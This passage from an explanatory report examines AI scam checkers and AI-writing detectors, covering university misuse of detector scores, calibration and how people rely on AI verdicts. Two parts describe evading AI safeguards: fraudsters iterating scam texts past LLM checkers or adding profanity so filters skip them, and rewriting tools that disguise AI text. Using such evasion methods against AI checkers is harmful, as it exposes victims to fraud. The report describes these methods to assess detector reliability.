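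The researchers included two emails that GPT-3.5 had misclassified when they tested it beforehand, and they report that people agreed with the chatbot on these as often as on the others. This is hard to believe for one of them, a fake job offer. About 89% of people said they agreed with the chatbot, which had supposedly called the email legitimate, yet 97% classified it as spam. The chatbot probably gave many participants a different answer from the one it had given the researchers. The other email was a genuine message from Amazon that the chatbot had called spam. Among people with the chatbot, 19% recognised the email as genuine, compared with 28% of people without it, though this difference could be due to chance.

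Neither experiment shows what people would do with their own money at stake, because participants knew the task was to spot phishing or spam and could lose nothing by being wrong. There is even less evidence on how people respond to the new phone alerts.

### Why a scam is different from a picture

Scams are rare among the messages a person receives. If 1% of messages were malicious, only about 36% of SmishX's flags would be correct, and someone who received 30 messages a day would see a false alarm roughly every other day. According to the researchers, the few errors involved messages from relatives asking for personal details, and a list of trusted contacts could prevent many of them.

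Scams are common, however, among the messages that people ask about. Topcuoglu and colleagues collected posts from a Reddit forum under the heading "Is this a scam?" and kept 1,270. They labelled 716 as scams, 118 as clean and 436 as uncertain. If GPT-5 missed 18.8% of the 716 scams, it would clear about 135, more than the 118 clean messages. When a message already looks suspicious, an all-clear is therefore much weaker evidence that it is safe than the checker's overall accuracy suggests.

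The costs are also lopsided. A person who doubts a genuine message from a bank can phone the number on the back of the card, while a person who believes a fake one may lose their savings. It makes sense to be careful whenever

probability of a scam × possible loss > cost of checking.

If checking a message takes £2 worth of time and the possible loss is £1,000, checking is worthwhile when the chance of a scam is above 0.2%. A flag that is right 36% of the time is then well worth heeding, although a teacher or an interviewer should not accuse anyone on such evidence. But a person who heeds every flag will see mostly false alarms, and the experiments suggest that this teaches people to stop heeding them. High stakes may not correct the habit. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* describes a 2021 study by Chen, Zahedi, Abbasi and Dobolyi in which people were worse at matching their trust in a phishing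 detector to its quality when the possible consequences were more severe.

The same arithmetic is a reason not to give a plain "legitimate" verdict, because the user bears the loss if it is wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that a checker report only that it didn't find enough evidence of phishing and advise people to use the company's official app or website instead of the link.

Fraudsters also adapt their messages to get past checkers. Wang and colleagues needed several rounds of attempts to write a message that got past SmishX, which had caught every phishing text in its main test. A criminal can do the same with any publicly available checker, then send the successful version to thousands of people. A checker's accuracy on past scams will therefore overstate how well it protects people from new ones. Some evasions may be very simple. OpenAI's service rejected 6,149 of Lu and Butler's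 scam messages without evaluating them because of content such as profanity, and Lu and Butler point out that a fraudster could add swear words on purpose.

A fraudster on the phone can persuade a victim to ignore a warning by saying that the bank's security check always triggers it. Kade (2026), in *Android December Scam Protections*, reports that Android phones now block Developer options, a menu of advanced settings, during calls with strangers. Even a victim who fully believes the caller can't change those settings until the call ends. But the user can't override a mistaken block either, so a phone that locks settings or hangs up needs a lower false alarm rate than one that only shows a banner.

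## What happens when schools treat a detector's score as evidence?

When a teacher acts on a detector's false flag, the student suffers most of the harm and may get a zero or a disciplinary record, or even lose their place on the course. By comparison, someone who heeds a false scam warning usually loses only a few minutes. Universities and detector companies generally say that a score should only start an inquiry, yet some teachers have submitted one as their only evidence.

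### What the teacher sees

Many universities check for plagiarism with Turnitin's software, which also shows the results of its AI detector. According to Turnitin's guide for teachers, the detector gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, labels the sentences above a threshold as AI, and reports the percentage it has labelled. A result of 100% means that every sentence it assessed crossed the threshold, not that AI certainly wrote the essay. The detector skips lists, references and tables, and shows any result below 20% only as an asterisk, to avoid false positives. Students can't see the result unless the teacher sends it to them.

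Turnitin shows the AI score alongside a similarity score, the percentage of the text that matches documents in its collection. A teacher can open a matching source and compare the passages, and the student can reply that the passage was a quotation or a stock phrase. An AI score has no source to open, and Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, point out that nobody can cross-check it against evidence. The report highlights sentences, but this only shows the student which ones crossed the program's threshold, and the student then has to prove that they didn't use AI.

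*Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports a survey of 806 American teachers of grades 6 to 12 for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group. Of these teachers, 43% regularly used AI detectors and another 27% had tried them. Fewer than one in five said that a student at their school had faced an accusation of AI cheating that nobody could prove or that turned out to be wrong. According to K-12 Dive, an earlier survey by the same group found that two-thirds of teachers had no guidance from their school on what to do when they suspected a student.

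Rules against relying on the score alone don't always work. The University of Melbourne requires staff to consider other evidence before they report a student, but interviews by its student magazine, Farrago, suggest that staff often don't clearly distinguish a flag from evidence. RNZ (2025) reported that the burden of proof fell on the student at Australian Catholic University. The university said it had dismissed about a quarter of all misconduct referrals after investigation, and had immediately dismissed any case that rested only on Turnitin's detector. Students in those cases avoided a finding of misconduct but had still been accused.

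### Newby v. Adelphi University

A New York court examined one such accusation in January 2026, in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*. Marber (2026) recounts that Orion Newby, an autistic student, started at Adelphi University in August 2024 and joined its support programme for students with autism and similar conditions. A tutor from the programme helped him with an essay for a world civilisation course. The professor gave the essay a zero, then asked whether Newby had written it with Grammarly, a writing assistant with generative features. Newby denied it.

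Newby's professor reported him to the university's academic integrity officer the same day, citing a Turnitin score of 100%. The professor added that Newby said AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's own and ZeroGPT, and both gave a 0% chance of AI writing. Newby sent these results to the officer with a written denial. The officer replied that the professor had found him responsible, and ordered him to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or be barred from registering for courses.

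The next day, the professor emailed Newby that he had expected the officer's team to study the file and make its own decision. Instead, it seemed that the system "defaults you as responsible" unless the student objects again, and he advised Newby to do so. By this account, the office had treated the professor's report as the decision. Newby appealed, and two days later the same officer turned him down, writing that a group of faculty had found the professor's evidence sufficient.

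Courts in New York give private universities wide discretion over discipline. They ask only whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules substantially. Marber, the judge, annulled the finding for several reasons:

- The professor's email undermined the accusation on which everything else rested.
- The officer had not considered the results from the other two detectors, although the university's code promised a meaningful hearing and a decision on the balance of the evidence.
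- The officer who issued the decision also heard the appeal, which defeated the purpose of having one.
- Newby had not had the chance to consult an adviser of his choice, another right in the code.

The judge ordered Adelphi to clear the student's record. She did not rule on whether Turnitin or any other detector is reliable, or on who wrote the essay. The three scores conflicted, so at least one detector was wrong, but the court didn't need to decide which. If a university considered all the evidence and sent the appeal to someone new, it might reach the same finding, and a court might uphold it. The case is therefore a precedent about procedure, and a modest one because it comes from a trial-level court.

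### Washington State's arithmetic

Two weeks later, Washington State University cancelled its subscription to Turnitin's AI detector, though it kept the plagiarism checker. Davis (2026), a vice provost, explained the decision to instructors in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 pieces of work at the university in autumn 2024, so he reasoned that even a 1% false positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags in one term. He also reported that students were increasingly distressed and angry over false accusations, and that they couldn't raise a problem early because they never saw the score.

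The figure of 1,485 wrong flags is an estimate, not a count, based on Turnitin's advertised rate and the assumption that a human wrote every submission. Turnitin promises a rate *under* 1%, which it checks on 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. The rate for first-year essays could be higher or lower. A flag also doesn't always lead to an accusation, because a teacher may look at it and do nothing.

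The estimate also doesn't show how often a flag is right. Turnitin reported that 10% of recent Australian submissions were more than 80% AI-written (Jha, 2026, *More than 50% of Australian university assignments used AI*). If 10% of the work at Washington State was also AI-written, and the detector caught 85% of it, it would have correctly flagged about 12,600 pieces of work and wrongly flagged about 1,300, so about nine in ten flags would be right. Someone who cares about the number of students wrongly flagged will still find 1,300 alarming, but the 90% is more relevant to deciding whether to take a flag seriously.

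Davis's other statistic is stronger because it comes from real cases. Between 2023 and 2025, a third of the hearing board's cases about AI use ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the board would not rely on a detector's output alone. This doesn't mean that a third of the accused students were innocent.

Instructors objected to the cancellation. A post in the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* criticizes the lack of warning in the middle of a semester and questions how the university measured students' distress. It mainly argues that the university already prohibited cases based on the detector alone, so the university was blaming the tool for a use that broke its own rules. Some instructors had found the score useful as a prompt to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing or look for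 firmer evidence. The post adds that online courses built around writing can't easily switch to in-person exams.

If a third of the AI cases reached the board with nothing but a score, the rule had plainly not stopped instructors from bringing them. The board rejected those cases, so the rule did work at the last stage, but by then the students had been through the process. That process can be hard on people. The University of Western Australia's *New research shows students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* fits with what Davis described, though it is based on only 22 students who had faced an investigation, and not all of them were necessarily innocent or accused of using AI.

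Mashabane (2026), in *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, reports that some South African universities have also dropped detectors and many others don't treat their results as conclusive. Universities sometimes cancel for reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University let its contract lapse on legal advice because the terms had changed, according to its *Turnitin AI Writing Detection* (2026).

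### Whom the errors fall on

An average false positive rate of 1% could hide a much higher rate for some students. If honest students each hand in 40 essays during a degree, and each essay has an independent 1% chance of being wrongly flagged, about a third of those students would be flagged at least once. If the errors instead cluster on people who write in a certain way, fewer students are affected, but the same students get flagged repeatedly. A teacher could easily take the third flag as confirmation of the first two, even though the student's writing style caused all three.

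Chambers and Kelley tested whether a detector flags autistic people's writing more often than other people's. They ran about 60,000 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and the rest from general forums with a similar style of post, through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of the posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the others. Adjusted for length and other features of the text, the odds of a flag were 25% higher for the autism forums. When every post was cut to exactly 300 words, the detector flagged 1.7% of the autism forum posts and 1.2% of the others, and the adjusted odds were 50% higher for the autism forums.

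In absolute terms, this is five more wrong flags per thousand posts. The detector was several generations old, and the researchers tested it on forum posts whose authors they could classify only by where they posted. Some of the newer posts may have been AI-written. The study doesn't show how large the gap is today, but it is a good reason to test current products on autistic students' essays, which nobody seems to have done at scale.

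Evidence about people who write in a second language has changed more. Seven detectors had high error rates on their writing in 2023, but Schnell warns that those rates may not hold for current systems. Isley and colleagues found no extra false flags for international applicants or for people who had taken an English test. Chambers and Kelley mention that Turnitin reported a gap only for texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, though that is the company's own finding.

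The largest recent study seems to contradict this. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on 135,389 manuscripts by non-native writers of English, before and after professional editing. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%. But the study tested only freely available research programs, at their standard settings. Four of them flagged practically everything, so they are useless for any writer and their results are weak evidence of bias. The study also had no native writers for comparison, and one of its authors works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

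The paper also found that editing changed how often detectors flagged manuscripts. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25.2% of the originals and 31.6% of the edited versions, while MAGE flagged 16.7% of the originals and 7.6% of the edited versions. The authors and the content hadn't changed, so these detectors were partly reacting to how polished the writing was. A student who pays for proofreading, or whose tutor corrects the grammar, could raise or lower the score without using a chatbot.

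### Polished text and disguised text

Students increasingly get that polish from AI, and schools differ on whether this is allowed. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts. They had a Gemini model improve the prose of each abstract and write a new one from the full article. They then ran both versions through Undetectable AI, which rewrites text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The table shows the share that each detector flagged, for abstracts first published between 2013 and 2015.

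| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original, polished by AI | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract, written by AI | 97% | 84% |
| All AI versions, after disguise | 1.5% | 4% |

Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing carries more risk of punishment than deliberate evasion. The claim about evasion is well supported, at least for these versions of the detectors and this disguising program. Turnitin says that it can recognise disguised English text, but Karr and colleagues didn't test it. The claim about editing depends on what "honest" means. The instructions asked the model to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar, and many teachers would object to it. The detectors correctly detected that AI had reworded the text, but they can't determine whether the ideas were the student's, which is usually what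 the teacher wants to know.

*Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), a set of interviews with educators, describes a student whose programme wanted to expel her after a detector scored her work at 98% AI. She explained that she had written it in Chinese, run it through Google Translate and then Grammarly, and had a friend correct it. The detector may have correctly identified machine-made English, but she may still have been the author in every sense that mattered to the course.

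Disguising AI text also changes who gets flagged. If the most determined cheats pay for a program that hides their text, the remaining flags fall on careless cheats, students who polished their own work, and students who did neither. A detector's flags could become steadily less reliable even if its false positive rate stayed as advertised, because it would be catching fewer cheats.

### How much teachers trust the score

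Vital, Balahadia and colleagues (2025), in *Teachers' Perspectives on the Use of AI Detection Tools*, surveyed 213 teachers in the Philippines in early 2025. Their trust in detectors to identify AI writing accurately averaged 3.62 on a five-point scale, although 58.7% of them had neither used a detector nor been trained in one. This suggests that much of their trust came from something other than experience with the tools. Teachers who trusted detectors more also thought them fairer (a correlation of 0.70), partly because the two sets of questions overlap. The survey can't show which attitude came first.

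University staff may be more sceptical. In Chowdhury and Khan's survey (*Evaluation in the Age of AI*, 2026), 15 of 20 respondents said their institution relied heavily on detection software, but only four had high confidence in it. The sample was small and included some students, so this is very weak evidence.

The Filipino teachers also said they were more likely to turn to a detector when they already suspected a student (3.76 out of 5). This can be sensible, but not when the suspicion and the score are based on the same features of the text. *Mapping Instructors' Attitudes Towards Cheating with AI* (2026), a study of posts on an online forum, quotes an instructor who reported that two detectors had flagged a text as AI-written and that "the cheating jumps off the page even without the detector". If smooth, generic prose led to both detectors' results and the instructor's own judgment,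 the three together would be closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### The case for a prompt to look further

People who read student writing still suspect AI use when they have no detector. In *Don't Forget the Teachers*, ten educators said they relied on intuition to spot AI writing, and three on detectors. Isley and colleagues studied an admissions office that used no detection software. Applicants who submitted AI-written essays in 2023 and 2024 were less likely to get in than similar applicants who didn't, by about 3.5 percentage points for a typical user. In an experiment, the office's staff gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether GPTZero had flagged the essay. GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays the staff suspected. If it was right, those essays were the writers' own work, and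 the writers would never learn of the suspicion or be able to appeal.

The best current detectors very rarely flag whole human-written essays in English, so they could protect some students whose teachers wrongly suspect them of using AI, but only if those teachers treat low scores as evidence as well as high ones. Washington State's memo cites research in which human experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts, a higher rate than the one that led the university to cancel its detector.

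If nine in ten flags were right, a detector's score alone would seem to meet the usual standard of proof in university discipline, that misconduct is more likely than not. This is the hardest argument to answer for those who want to exclude scores. But that figure depends on a guess about how many students cheat and on an error rate that the seller measured on other people's writing. It also counts using AI to polish writing as misconduct. And a student has no way to answer a score, whereas almost any other evidence gives her something to explain.

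Karr and colleagues recommend combining the score with drafts, revision history, disclosed AI use and the student's own account of the work. This additional evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on style, but a student can retype a chatbot's answer by hand, and a missing history may only mean that she wrote in a program that doesn't keep one. Comparing an essay with supervised work isn't decisive either. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (2026) cites a study of about 2,000 students, from before modern chatbots were available, in which unsupervised exam scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the same students' supervised performance. Plenty of honest students will do much better in one setting than in the other.

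Much therefore depends on the school's procedure. The failures in Newby's case suggest that, at a minimum, the student should see the report, someone should read her evidence, an identifiable person should make the decision, and a different person should hear the appeal. A school could also measure its detector's false positive rate, which Washington State had to guess, by running the detector on essays its own students submitted before ChatGPT was released, as Isley and colleagues did with old applications. If it also recorded how many flagged essays its inquiries cleared, it would learn about false positives among current students.

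Following up flags takes time. In the example above, Washington State would have had about 14,000 flags in a single term, and spending an hour on each would occupy eight people for a year. A school without that much staff time could follow up only very high scores on assignments that count heavily towards a degree, or take Davis's advice and redesign its assessments to include parts that students complete under secure conditions. Otherwise, a teacher with forty essays to mark will be tempted to decide by the score alone.

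## How should a verdict show its uncertainty?

A teacher who acts on a detector's score assumes that a high score means the detector is usually right. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Developers can measure it and often improve it, but experiments show that people struggle to use even a well-calibrated score, and that the way the score is presented matters.

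### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its verdicts at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and the same holds at every other level. To check this, a tester takes verdicts on items whose true origin is known, groups them by confidence, and counts how many in each group were right. The table shows this check for two imaginary detectors with 400 verdicts each.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right, detector A | Right, detector B |
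|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 55 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 61 |
| 80% | 100 | 80 | 68 |
| 90% | 100 | 90 | 76 |

Detector A is well calibrated. Detector B is overconfident by 10 points, which is the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, called the expected calibration error. Someone who sees only the confidence scores can't tell the two detectors apart, although A is right 75% of the time and B only 65%.

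Developers can often correct a system's confidence scores without retraining it. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024), in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, trained a program to recognise skin cancer in photographs. On the 15 photographs they later used in an experiment, its confidence averaged 88%, but it was right on only 12 (80%). They then used cases with known answers to adjust its scores to match how often it was right, which lowered its average confidence to 80%.

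A detector can be well calibrated and still be useless. If half of the pictures in a collection are fake, a program that gives every picture a 50% chance of being fake is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't help the user tell the fake pictures from the real ones.

### Three numbers that look alike

A verdict can come with three percentages that users easily confuse. Overall accuracy is the share of test items the system got right. Confidence is the system's score for this verdict. The third is the probability that the item is fake, which also depends on how common fakes are where it came from.

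*Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experimental social media feed that shows viewers an AI-image detector's confidence and its measured accuracy. In a test with equal numbers of real and wholly AI-made images, the detector was 85% accurate, catching 73% of the AI images and wrongly flagging 3% of the real ones.

Suppose the detector flags a picture with a score of 0.95. Its 85% test result describes the whole test, so it is the same for a sharp picture as for a blurry one. The 0.95 is the program's own output, and it matches how often such flags are correct only if somebody has calibrated it. If half of the pictures in a feed are AI-made, about 96% of the detector's flags will be correct. If one in a hundred is AI-made, only about 20% will be. The detector did worse on real photographs that someone had partly altered with AI, catching 35% of them and wrongly flagging 6% of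 the originals. If one in a hundred pictures in the feed were altered this way and the rest were real, about 6% of its flags would be correct.

Some detectors' scores are not meant as probabilities. *DeepFake-O-Meter v2.0* (2024) presents a public website that runs a user's file through several research detectors. The paper describes each score as a measure of how much the file resembles the real or fake examples in that detector's training data, and warns against treating the score as a definite result.

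### When the confidence is wrong

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how miscalibrated AI confidence affects people. In their first experiment, 126 people looked at photographs and judged whether each showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage and could change their own. The AI was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its average confidence was 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third.

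Only 29% of people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one recognised that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated, and most thought it was appropriate. Compared with the calibrated AI, the overconfident one led people to accept more wrong advice, and the underconfident one led them to reject more correct advice.

A second experiment, with another 126 people, added a warning. Before ten practice photographs, participants read whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned after each photograph whether they had been right, and at the end how accurate the AI had been. The table shows the results for the 30 photographs that followed the practice in each experiment.

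| AI's average confidence | Advice adopted, no warning | Gain in accuracy, no warning | Advice adopted, with warning | Gain in accuracy, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

The warning worked in that about three-quarters of people now recognised the miscalibration. People with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often, but they also rejected right advice more often, and their accuracy barely improved. People with the underconfident AI should have followed it more often than its scores suggested, but they didn't detectably do so. Both groups also came to doubt the accuracy of the AI's answers, though that accuracy hadn't changed. The warning's wording may have contributed, because its example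 of an overconfident AI claimed 90% confidence and was right 70% of the time, while the AI people worked with was off by only 10 points.

It therefore seems better to correct a score than to warn people about it. The experiment doesn't show whether a miscalibrated score is worse than no score, because every group saw a score. It also tested only a loose form of calibration, in which average confidence matched average accuracy. Still, the calibrated AI may have helped considerably. People who judged the photographs alone were right 65% of the time. If the group with the calibrated AI started from about that level, its accuracy rose to about 77%, higher than the AI's own.

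### What people think "confidence" means

Even a perfectly calibrated "85% confident" can mislead a reader who misunderstands what the percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight young Americans about how a chatbot might show its confidence. Some read a percentage as the probability that the answer was correct. Others thought it showed how much sources agreed, or how closely the answer followed its source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the same interview.

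Someone who reads 85% as a probability knows that about one in seven such answers will be wrong and may check an important one, while someone who reads it as proof that the answer has already been checked has no reason to look further.

Warren and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta at the time, then ran an experiment with 5,151 Americans who use AI. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right for some people and wrong for others. The wrong answer about the drug gave a starting dose five times too high. Some saw no indicator, and others saw a confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, or sources with a sentence that expressed high or low confidence.

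The indicators made little difference. People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 on average and that of low-confidence answers at 3.62, which is still above the middle of the scale. Labels produced the most initial trust and percentages the least, though the interviewees had mostly preferred percentages. Lower trust was appropriate for everyone who saw a wrong answer, so this result doesn't count against percentages.

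When the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected trust, which is unsurprising because people who know the answer don't need an estimate. But trust fell more on average after high-confidence answers than after low-confidence ones, and Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should err towards caution. The city photographs are a reason to be careful with that advice, because understated confidence reduced people's accuracy there about as much as overstated confidence did. The chatbot experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot, so it couldn't show the harm of ignoring good answers.

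### Percentages, phrases and counts

A tool can express the same uncertainty in several ways. Suppose a detector flags an essay in a setting where only 16% of flags are correct, as in Schnell's example.

| Form | Possible wording | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "16% likely to be AI-written" | City photographs, skin photographs, chatbot answers, lie detection |
| Phrase | "Probably written by a person" | Fact-checking, chatbot answers, general research on language |
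| Count | "Of 100 essays flagged like this, 16 are AI-written" | Skin photographs |
| "Cannot tell" | "This text is too short to judge" | Hospital treatment, personal finance, wildlife photographs |
| Test statement | "Tested on English essays; unreliable on translations" | AI-made and edited images on social media |

Most of this evidence comes from tasks other than judging whether something is real or true, so it may not carry over.

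**Percentages** are precise, but people often don't act on them. Cao and colleagues asked 50 people, mostly young and well educated, to judge whether moles were cancerous, with advice from the program described above. One group saw only the program's verdicts, while the others also saw its raw confidence as a percentage, its calibrated confidence as a percentage, or a count. In the groups shown percentages, people who disagreed with the program were no more likely to switch to its answer when its confidence was high than when it was low. Calibrating the percentages made no detectable difference, perhaps because it changed them by only about eight points on average.

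Phrases such as "very likely" feel more natural to most people than numbers, but numbers are less ambiguous, according to research cited in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025). That paper also found that models could learn to express their uncertainty about as faithfully in words as in numbers, so a designer can choose whichever suits the reader. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) reports that people broadly agree on the meaning of five expressions, from "very likely" to "very unlikely". Negative phrases produce less precise estimates than positive ones, which is a reason to write "likely AI-made" instead of "unlikely to be genuine".

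Language models convert phrases that express uncertainty into numbers much as people do, but a model's own estimate of whether the statement is true distorts the result far more than a person's does. A chatbot that puts another tool's score into words, or turns its words into a score, might therefore change the meaning.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) summarises earlier experiments in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people rely less on wrong answers, and similar cues made them more likely to check for themselves. But stated certainty can make people surer of their own decisions without good reason. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people judged claims with the help of an AI fact-checker. Their confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.9 out of 7 when the AI expressed high certainty and 5.6 when it expressed low certainty. Their confidence differed less, by about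 0.14 points, depending on whether the AI's advice was correct.

**Counts** had the best result in the skin experiment. One message said that in 100 samples like this, the AI would predict 72 to be benign and be right about 51 of them. People who saw messages like this switched to the AI's answer more often when it was more confident, as a confidence score is meant to encourage. They didn't feel they understood the information any better than the other groups did. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the finding needs repeating. The message was also complicated, and a single count, such as "16 of 100", might work better.

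Showing confidence as counts didn't protect people from wrong advice. When the program was wrong and disagreed with them, people gave way in 12 of 21 cases with counts and in 8 of 18 with no confidence information, a difference that could easily be chance. Tracking the program's confidence doesn't help when the program is confident but wrong. It was 94% sure that one melanoma was harmless, although 86% of participants had recognised it as cancer before seeing the advice.

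### Letting the tool say "cannot tell"

A tool can also decline to give a verdict when it has too little evidence. *How Short Is Too Short?* proposes a rule for AI-text detectors. Under this rule, developers group human-written passages by length and set a separate threshold for each group, so that the detector wrongly flags only a chosen share of the passages in it. They then estimate how much AI text of that length the detector would catch at that threshold. If even an optimistic estimate falls below a minimum, the tool reports "insufficient evidence at this length" for every passage of that length. With a minimum of 80%, the three detectors tested in the paper would probably give no verdict on nearly every passage of 200 tokens or fewer, which covers most social media posts.

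Withholding a verdict is more honest than guessing, but people may still draw conclusions from it. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) studied 259 clinicians who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute breathing failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or any combination of them, and an AI estimated the likelihood of each. When the AI's estimate was wrong, one group saw it anyway, while the other saw the message "the model defers to you".

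| On conditions the AI would have got wrong | Right treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| With the AI's wrong estimate | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| With "the model defers to you" | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Having the AI defer prevented the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed ones than they did without the AI. They may have read the missing estimate as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box to confirm that the AI was giving no opinion. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test this difference reliably.

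Deferring might help less in real use than it did here, because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and withheld every wrong estimate. A real system has to predict which of its estimates are wrong.

Someone who asks about a suspicious picture might likewise take "cannot tell" to mean that the checker found nothing wrong. DeVerna's experiment gives a hint of this, since an "unsure" answer from ChatGPT raised belief in two false headlines. A checker could add that its answer is not a sign that the picture is genuine, but the clinicians' ticked box suggests such a sentence may not be enough.

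The wording of a deferral may also matter. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) tested several ways of telling people that an AI was leaving a decision to them while they looked for animals in wildlife photographs. Jabbour and colleagues report that deferring reduced the harm from inaccurate AI in that study. Participants there saw either the AI's whole answer or none of it, so they had no partial result to misread.

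Saying "cannot tell" can also change how people respond to later verdicts. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. One group received advice on every decision. The other group was told that the AI would advise when its input would be beneficial, then saw "No advice available" for two randomly chosen decisions.

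On the last two decisions, both groups received sound advice. Among people who rated their own financial skills highly, 38% of those who had always received advice accepted it, compared with 53% of those whose AI had sometimes abstained. Among everyone else, the rates were 73% and 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The confident participants also seemed to find the task less tiring when the AI sometimes abstained.

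People tend to overrate their skill at spotting deepfakes, so an image checker that sometimes abstains might lead them to take its other verdicts more seriously. That would help only if those verdicts were accurate enough to justify it. In the finance experiment, the abstentions were random, so they were no evidence that the remaining advice was better.

### Saying what was tested

A verdict can also come with a short account of the tool's tests and known weaknesses. The detection panel in LeeYouk's feed listed the detector's training data and measured accuracy next to its confidence. Fifteen viewers tried the feed with posts about the conflict between the United States and Iran. The confidence score made an impression on one viewer, but the technical information didn't. This viewer wrote that they didn't know how the named training datasets worked, but added, "It does appear very confident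 though."

Twelve of the 15 viewers believed that the feed's combination of creators' disclosures and automatic detection could accurately identify AI content. In tests that combined wholly AI-made and edited images, the detector had caught only 54% of the fakes. The viewers had little chance to discover this, because the study used only AI images that the detector had correctly flagged.

Publishing a single accuracy figure can make people rely on an AI more, even when its accuracy is poor. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on detecting deception in which showing any accuracy figure had this effect, even a figure of 50% on a two-way question. A separate figure for each kind of item would be more informative, but users can't always tell which one applies. Someone who learns that a detector is 85% accurate on wholly generated images and 64.5% accurate on edited ones may still not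 know which kind they are looking at.

When a program can detect that a text's length or language is outside its limits, it would do better to answer "cannot tell". The written statement then only needs to cover limits that the user alone can recognise, such as a caption that might be false or an essay that a student wrote in another language and had translated.

### When a calibrated score moves

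Calibration holds only for material like that on which the developers measured it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a standard text classifier on academic peer reviews. With 1% of human texts wrongly flagged in each benchmark, it caught 99.9% of the AI-written reviews in its own benchmark but only 3.4% of the AI-written texts in a benchmark of mixed subjects. They also trained detectors on nine subjects and tested them on a tenth, where many human texts received a near-certain "machine" score. A reader who saw "99% AI" on one of those texts would have had no sign that the detector had not been trained on that subject.

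*Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) reports that adjusting image detectors' scores with a single number, without retraining them, greatly improved their performance on new kinds of images. But someone has to make that adjustment for each new setting, and an ordinary user can't.

The score also has to match the base rate where people use it, because a score calibrated on an even mix of real and fake items overstates the chance of a fake where fakes are rare. Jabbour and colleagues adjusted their AI's scores to how common each disease was among the patients. A public checker has no single base rate to use, because the same website may serve a teacher with an honest class and a fact-checker with a file of suspected fakes. It could show how the result changes with the base rate, or ask the user how common fakes are. But a teacher who suspects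 a student might choose too high a rate, and the score would then confirm the suspicion.

People may also resist an accusatory score even when it is right for its setting, as participants in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* partly did.

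## Does regular use of AI verdicts weaken people's own judgement?

Even accurate AI verdicts that state their uncertainty honestly can do harm if the people who rely on them stop practising their own judgement. AI help might have no lasting effect, or it might leave people worse at judging for themselves than if they had never had it. To find out which, researchers have to test people later without AI and compare those who had used it with those who had not.

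| Possible effect of AI help | What the later test would show |
|---|---|
| No lasting benefit | AI users do no better than people who did something unrelated |
| Lost practice | AI users do worse than people who spent the time checking for themselves |
| Weakened judgement | AI users do worse than people who did something unrelated |

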